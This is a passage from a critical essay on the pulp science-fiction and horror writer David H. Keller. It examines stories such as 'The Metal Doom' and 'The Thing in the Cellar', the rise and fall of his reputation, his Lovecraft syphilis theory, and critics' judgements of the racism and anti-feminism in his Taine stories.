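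*Hugo's Robots* calls the story an amazing piece of prediction but a weak piece of fiction, with a solution that is "a little too easy". The retrospective finds the story's faith in a small controlling elite the hardest part to accept today. Both criticisms are right, but the second is more serious because Ball chooses the group, pays its members and answers to nobody. Keller has the theatre owners buy up television to protect their profits, then gives even greater power to one rich man because he means well.

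### "The Metal Doom" (May–July 1932)

By 1932 Keller was selling to Sloane, who ran this short novel in three parts. All the metal in the world begins to rust away, and advanced civilisation collapses. The chemistry is wrong, since gold doesn't rust, but the catastrophe is more complete than Miller's. The pedestrians could still use a saw or a steel ploughshare, and Miller could still tell the time, whereas people without metal have no nails, needles, axes or surgical instruments.

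The magazine's notice of the second part, in the May 1932 issue of Amazing Stories, describes "a sudden transition to a second stone age" and calls it quite logical that only a small minority of the population could adapt. This is Keller's usual complaint about dependence on machines. The motorists in his 1928 story had lost the use of their legs, but the people of "The Metal Doom" have sound bodies and still can't manage, because they have never had to make anything for themselves. The serial came out in one of the worst years of the Depression, when many readers had already seen factories stand idle.

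Clute puts the novel among those of Keller's stories that "start strongly but dwindle into inconsequence". This kind of story would be hard to sustain because the idea is used up once the metal has gone, and the writer has to fill two more instalments with how people live afterwards. Keller avoided this problem in "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" by skipping a hundred years.

### "The Thing in the Cellar" (March 1932)

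This very short story from *Weird Tales* is about a house with a cellar far older and larger than the house itself. Part of the cellar lies behind a barricade that nobody has crossed for hundreds of years. Keller spends a good deal of the story describing the door between the cellar and the kitchen. It is thick oak with huge iron hinges and a massive lock, the kind of door people build to keep something outside.

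Tommy Tucker, an only child, is cheerful in the parlour, the dining room and upstairs. He has been unhappy in the kitchen since he was a baby, and he is terrified whenever the cellar door is open. His parents use the cellar without fear. When he reaches school age they consult a doctor, who dismisses the fear as childish nonsense and tells them to nail the door open and leave the boy alone in the kitchen for an hour. They do, and find him dead and horribly mutilated by something Keller never identifies.

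In his entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Clute reads the story as "a hydraulic metaphor (in the Freudian manner)". Freud often described the mind as if it held a fluid under pressure. People push unwelcome wishes and fears out of consciousness, but these stay under pressure and tend to force their way back up. On this reading, the rooms where Tommy is happy are the conscious mind, the cellar is the unconscious, and the door is repression, the barrier between the two. The story's details fit this reading, since the cellar is older and bigger than the house, the family hardly thinks about it, and disaster follows when somebody fixes the door open.

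Keller knew these ideas well, having explained them to magazine readers in 1928. In "The Abyss", a short novel he published in 1948, a drug removes people's repressions, with terrible results. The Freudian reading is therefore a good one, and Keller may well have intended it. But Tommy's fear doesn't fit Freud's view that a child's phobia usually stands for something else. Freud's best-known young patient feared horses, and Freud traced this to the boy's fear of his father. In Tommy's case there really is a thing in the cellar, and an analyst who looked for a hidden meaning would have lost him, as the family doctor did.

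Keller blames the adults, and most of all the doctor, who explains the fear away without going to look. This is an uncomfortable story for a psychiatrist to write, and Keller may have drawn partly on patients whose complaints turned out to be true.

Modern readers differ over how frightening the story is. *The Thing in the Cellar* (2023), a blog post, praises its simplicity but says it "did not particularly work on me". The blogger had seen comments from people who read it as children and thought it the scariest story they had ever read. A reader in *THE DEEP ONES* (2023), an online discussion of weird fiction, didn't find the ending especially unexpected. Probably everyone over the age of ten can foresee it. The dread comes from seeing what is about to happen while two kind parents get out the hammer and nails.

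### The five compared

| Story | Who or what does the harm | Does a machine act on its own? | What happens to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" | The motorists, then the pedestrians | No | The pedestrians destroy it |
| "The Psychophonic Nurse" | In Keller's view, the mother | No | The family gives it up |
| "The Threat of the Robot" | The companies that own it | No | Ball stops it, then restores it under supervision |
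| "The Metal Doom" | Rust | No | It crumbles |
| "The Thing in the Cellar" | The thing, with the adults' help | There is no machine | Does not apply |

Keller's machines do what their owners want. The nurse that responds to the baby's "seven" comes closest to having a will of its own, but it is only following instructions from the wrong person. Keller worries about the owners, who grow weak, cold or greedy because the machines work so well.

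Only "The Threat of the Robot" offers anything like reform, and even there the supervisors' one real sanction is to switch everything off. Keller seems to have had little interest in rules, taxes or shorter hours. He had also ruled out the obvious answer to Ball's nightmare, sharing what the machines produce. The motorists in his 1928 story already do that, and they are miserable even though every one of them has an income, a home, food and four paper suits a year.

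## Keller's reputation, from 1928 to the present

### The early admirers

Keller's first important admirer, Gernsback, was also selling his stories. According to Keller's 1947 retrospective in Fantasy Review, Gernsback promptly accepted "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" and offered to take a dozen more, though he later told Keller he thought every writer had only one good story in him. He probably liked Keller's work, since he kept buying it for years, but he also had several magazines to fill, and a label like "Kelleryarn" helped sell the next issue.

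Moskowitz was a fan, though he too had a book to promote when he wrote his 1947 introduction. Two years earlier he had written an article for the fanzine (amateur magazine) *Fantasy Times*, calling Keller "The Forgotten Man of Science-Fiction". Tentaclii quotes his verdict there that Keller was "consistently readable and enjoyable to a greater extent" than any other writer in the history of fantastic literature. Nobody else seems to have shared this view. Fantastic Writers and the Great War quotes his claim in the introduction that while others wrote of rocket ships and monsters, Keller wrote only of ordinary people. This isn't true of "The Conquerors" and its sequel "The Evening Star", in which a race of underground dwarfs seizes part of America and then sets out to colonise Venus. Moskowitz had called "The Evening Star" Keller's greatest novel in the 1945 article.

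Ordinary readers noticed "The Human Termites", which ran in *Science Wonder Stories* from September to November 1929. Keller started from *The Life of the White Ant*, a book by the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck that the magazine had reviewed a month earlier. Maeterlinck speculated that a termite colony shares one mind. In Keller's serial, central intelligences turn out to rule both termites and humans. John Clute, in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, calls the serial "almost delirious" and says it caused a considerable stir in fandom, the organised readers of science fiction. Fandom was so small then that a few dozen excited letters would have been a stir. Amazing Stories' *Wonder Histories, August 1929* quotes a letter from that month by a member of the new Science Correspondence Club, who reports that it had twenty-five members. Everett Bleiler, who later surveyed the fiction of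 the Gernsback magazines, found the serial "rather silly".

### Régis Messac and the French editions

Keller's most distinguished admirer was Régis Messac (1893–1945), a French teacher, novelist and critic. Messac taught at McGill University in Montreal from 1924 to 1929 and became a keen reader of the American pulps. According to *Régis Messac (1893-1945)* (Vas-Deyres, 2012), he corresponded with Gernsback, who hoped to involve him in *Amazing Stories*, but Messac resigned from McGill in January 1929 and returned to France.

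In France, Régis Messac started Les Hypermondes, which Vas-Deyres calls the country's first science fiction series. Only three volumes appeared. Two were Messac's own novels, according to *Régis Messac* from Fantastic Writers and the Great War, and the third was *La Guerre du lierre* (1936), his translation of Keller stories. It contained "The Ivy War", "The Psychophonic Nurse" and "Stenographer's Hands", which is about a company that breeds human beings to be perfect typists until inbreeding ruins them.

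Messac reportedly named Keller, not H. G. Wells, when asked who was the greatest living science fiction author. *Fantastic Writers and the Great War* repeats this without quoting Messac. Keller's own version doesn't mention Wells. He says that Messac had the job of choosing the best living science fiction author for a magazine, *Les Primaires*, and "selected me". Wells lived until 1946, so the choice did put Keller above him, but the direct comparison may have been added later. Messac's essay on Keller in the magazine's May–June 1939 issue would be the place to check. An English version appeared in the Winter 1949 issue of Derleth's magazine, *The Arkham Sampler*, according to Author Wars' *David Henry Keller and the Scientific Novel in the United States*.

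Keller also made *Les Primaires* sound grander than it was. Three village schoolteachers had founded it as a monthly of popular culture, and Messac joined in 1930, but Keller thought Messac had helped to found it to give "the cultured French" a view of living literature. It was a serious magazine, though, and published five of Keller's stories and part of his novel *The Eternal Conflict*.

Messac was a left-wing pacifist who supported women's rights, and Keller was close to his political opposite, but both disliked what machines were doing to people. While in Montreal, Messac had warned French readers that the standardisation of industry would lead to the standardisation of minds, which is the subject of Keller's "Stenographer's Hands".

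Swarthmore College Library has eight letters from Messac to Keller, the last dated August 7, 1939, less than four weeks before the war. The Germans deported Messac in 1943 after his arrest for resistance work, and he disappeared in the camps early in 1945.

### Why his standing fell

Clute's explanation is that Keller did not share the optimism of the Golden Age, the period that began in the late 1930s when John W. Campbell took over *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell's writers liked engineers who solved problems, while Keller's characters tended to switch off a machine that caused trouble. Swarthmore has about 160 issues of the magazines that carried his fiction, none of them *Astounding*.

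The new mood can't be the whole explanation, because Keller's output had already dropped to about five titles in 1935, two years before Campbell became an editor. Keller blamed the loss of Sloane and Farnsworth Wright, the editors who used to buy his stories. He wrote that their successors either didn't know him or saw nothing worthwhile in his plots and style. They wanted stories "timed to radio, air travel and the cinema", and he preferred to meander. His army duties also left him little time. In 1941 he was appearing in *Cosmic Stories* and *Stirring Science Stories*, whose editor, the fan Donald Wollheim, had almost no money to pay writers. One of these late stories, "The Red Death", in which a pandemic empties New York, is among the few that Clute calls strong.

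By the end of 1947, Fantasy Review was introducing Keller as a man who had "almost disappeared" from the magazines. The same issue reported Moskowitz's prediction that a Keller boom would follow the one then under way for Lovecraft, but it never came. The issue also reported that a small press, Hadley, had bought the Cornwall stories, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists no such book among his works.

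### Fandom and the honours of 1966

Keller had more success with fans than with editors. He wrote for dozens of fanzines, attended conventions, and became one of the first life members of the National Fantasy Fan Federation. Fancyclopedia quotes him as saying that constant contact with youth had "served to lessen the ravages of time". It also quotes Chad Oliver, who edited a satirical fanzine in 1948, as saying that Keller was "sending everything to fanzines" at the time.

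Not all fans were respectful. Swarthmore has a reply, signed "Kellerfan", to a poem called "Keller Can't Write". The library's inventory suggests, with a question mark, that Kellerfan was Keller's wife Celia. She promoted his work energetically at conventions, so some of the enthusiasm of the late 1940s may have come from her.

Keller died on July 13, 1966. Later that year, fans gave him the Big Heart Award for service to their community, recognising his kindness to them. First Fandom, a society of people who had been active in science fiction since before 1938, also inducted him into its Hall of Fame. He was the third person it honoured, after the space adventure writer E. E. "Doc" Smith and Gernsback. The Hall of Fame recognised a career that its members remembered from their youth, rather than judging whether his stories had lasted.

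### The Lovecraft theory

In 1948 Keller published "Shadows Over Lovecraft", an essay suggesting that H. P. Lovecraft had inherited syphilis from his parents. It was a reply to a biographical essay by the poet Winfield Townley Scott, according to Tentaclii, and it probably first appeared in the summer issue of *Fantasy Commentator*. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes this fanzine as scholarly and says it published original material by or about Keller and Lovecraft.

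The theory was influential partly because Keller had worked for many years in mental hospitals, where late syphilis of the brain was a common reason for admission. It also offered a neat explanation for a writer whose characters often discover something wrong in their ancestry. A University of Detroit symposium printed the essay in 1958, and a pulp convention's annual volume printed it in 2015, according to Author Wars' *Shadows Over Lovecraft*.

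Lovecraft's biographers now reject the idea that he was born with syphilis. His father did die in a mental hospital in 1898, almost certainly of late syphilis, but a baby catches the disease from its mother, and there is no good evidence that Lovecraft's mother had it. The dates also make it unlikely that his father infected her. He broke down in 1893, and syphilis usually takes ten years or more to reach that stage. Untreated patients normally stop infecting sexual partners within a few years, so he was probably no longer infectious when he married in 1889. Keller should have known most of this. He made a more lasting contribution to Lovecraft studies by preserving Lovecraft's notebook of astronomical observations.

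### Race and women

"The Menace", a set of linked stories about Black conspiracies to take over the United States, appeared in *Amazing Stories Quarterly* in summer 1928. It introduced Taine of San Francisco, a Secret Service detective whom Keller used until 1947. In the first story, Black master criminals turn themselves white and try to seize New York. The last, "The Insane Avalanche", is about ridding the country of its Black people and poorer whites by violence and deportation. Bleiler called the stories "probably the most offensive to be found in early science-fiction".

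Bleiler, who had read an enormous number of stories by Keller's contemporaries, put Keller at the bottom when comparing him with them. That weakens the usual defence of an old writer, that everyone thought like that at the time, though plenty of people did and Gernsback evidently saw no difficulty in printing "The Menace".

Taine returned a year later in "The Feminine Metamorphosis". An aviation company refuses to promote Martha Belzer and admits it is only because she is a woman. She devises a conspiracy, and the richest woman in America pays for it. Its doctors run a charity hospital in China, where they operate on poor men and extract a substance from their glands. About five thousand women take the substance, become men, and rise to the top of American business. The conspirators are also putting something in a food for expectant mothers so that three girls are born for every boy, and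 they plan eventually to do without men. Taine, who has spied on the hospital in disguise, tells them that they are doomed because the Chinese patients had a disease that is mild in their own race but drives white people insane and kills them. Clute identifies the disease as syphilis.

The modern Amazing Stories website calls this story "more silly than hateful", apart from its casual racism towards the Chinese. That is a little generous. The narrator concedes that Belzer deserved her promotion, but Keller then condemns her and thousands of others to madness for wanting it. Taine tells them that they would have made loving wives and wonderful mothers "if they had been well advised". Keller wrote about another cruel woman in "Tiger Cat" (1937), an opera singer who tortures men into applauding her.

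Clute agrees with critics who fault the Taine stories for their treatment of race and their anti-feminism. He rightly contrasts the stories with Keller's mostly humane books on sex, which show that Keller could write about women with moderation when he was giving advice rather than inventing plots. Those books are less useful for judging Keller's treatment of race, because they were about sex and marriage.

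### What the critics make of him

Bleiler considered Keller "a very poor technician" with no ability to criticise his own work, but called a few of his stories excellent. These were like fables, detached from everyday life and from the conventions of science fiction. Clute thinks that Keller's inventiveness and gloom deserve more attention than they have received, but that he "fatally scanted the actual craft of writing". Isaac Asimov and Martin Greenberg were kinder, describing him in their 1985 anthology of stories from *Amazing Stories* as "one of the most conceptually sophisticated" science fiction writers of his time. However, they were introducing one of his best stories, "The Revolt of the Pedestrians", which even Bleiler thought powerful, and they had a commercial reason to praise him.

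These judgements are closer than they look, because all four critics admire at least some of Keller's ideas, and Asimov and Greenberg praise his concepts but not his prose. Brian Stableford seems to have had similarly mixed feelings in a 1982 essay. Fantastic Writers and the Great War quotes him calling "The Feminine Metamorphosis" perhaps Keller's "most nasty-minded story", but he also took the gloom of "The Metal Doom" seriously.

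Keller's account of his method partly explains the complaints. He wrote in 1947 that a story needs an idea, a good beginning and a good ending, and that once you have the idea "you've gone half the distance". He says very little about the middle, which is where Clute thinks the stories fail. Writing quickly can't have helped either. Keller recalled writing some 300,000 words in 49 consecutive days, about 6,000 a day, though much of this must have been medical journalism. When critics told him that his work was hopeless because no other pulp writer wrote as he did, he took it as a sign of success.

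### Did the war make him a pessimist?

Clute suspects that the First World War lies behind Keller's gloom, and he reads "The Human Termites" as partly a response to the horrors of mass combat. A doctor who treated soldiers with shell shock would have had reason to think civilisation fragile. Stableford quotes a character in "The Metal Doom" who says that "civilisation was sick" and had grown so fast that it was bound to decay.

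Keller's hospital work is a better explanation than the war. He had begun working with mental patients before America entered the war, and he says he was already writing stories about them in Illinois. His autobiography was about his twenty-five years with what he called the "abnormals of society", while his 1947 retrospective has only one short sentence on his service in the First World War. That doesn't prove much, since he is just as brief about leaving Pineville: "When Huey Long came in, I resigned". (This contradicts the story that Long dismissed him.) But the stories also fit the hospitals better than the war. Their civilisations mostly fall because people have grown comfortable and dependent, and their metaphor of sickness is more a doctor's than a soldier's.

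Researchers can test Clute's suggestion against the stories Keller wrote between 1903 and 1926, which Swarthmore has in a bound volume. If the ones from before 1917 are already gloomy, the war can't have been the main cause.

### Reprints

Arkham House published a second Keller collection, *The Folsom Flint and Other Curious Tales*, in 1969. Its print run was 2,031 copies, far smaller than that of *Tales from Underwood*. *Amazing Stories* and its companion *Fantastic* also ran several of his old stories in the later 1960s, when both relied heavily on cheap reprints. *Magazine of Horror* printed ten of the Cornwall stories, four of them for the first time, before it closed in 1971.

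Small editions followed at intervals. Hyperion Press reissued *Life Everlasting* in 1974, and in the late 1970s Patrick Adkins of New Orleans published *The Last Magician* (a selection from *Weird Tales*) and the first book edition of *The Human Termites*. Ramble House brought out *Keller Memento* in 2010, and Black Dog Books published *The Threat of the Robot and Other Nightmarish Futures* in 2012. Between 2011 and 2023 Armchair Fiction reissued seven of the longer magazine stories, each paired with another work. The last was *The Feminine Metamorphosis*, which had already appeared in anthologies such as *When Women Rule*. The encyclopedia lists no separate edition of "The Menace".

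General readers are more likely to meet Keller in an anthology. "The Thing in the Cellar" had been reprinted fourteen times by 1974. Harris (2018) notes in *Reading the Pulps #4* that "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" is in both the second volume of James Gunn's *The Road to Science Fiction* and Asimov and Greenberg's book. In France, too, his horror stories have lasted best. BDFI's *David H. Keller*, an entry in a French bibliography of imaginative fiction, lists "The Thing in the Cellar" in paperback anthologies from 1975 and 1989. It was also the title story of a 2007 French collection, *La Chose dans la cave*, which includes "Tiger Cat".

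Academics seem to have little interest in Keller, and enthusiasts online have written much of the recent work about him. The fullest current assessment is probably still Clute's entry, which the encyclopedia updated in August 2025. Clute expects Keller will never be fully appreciated.
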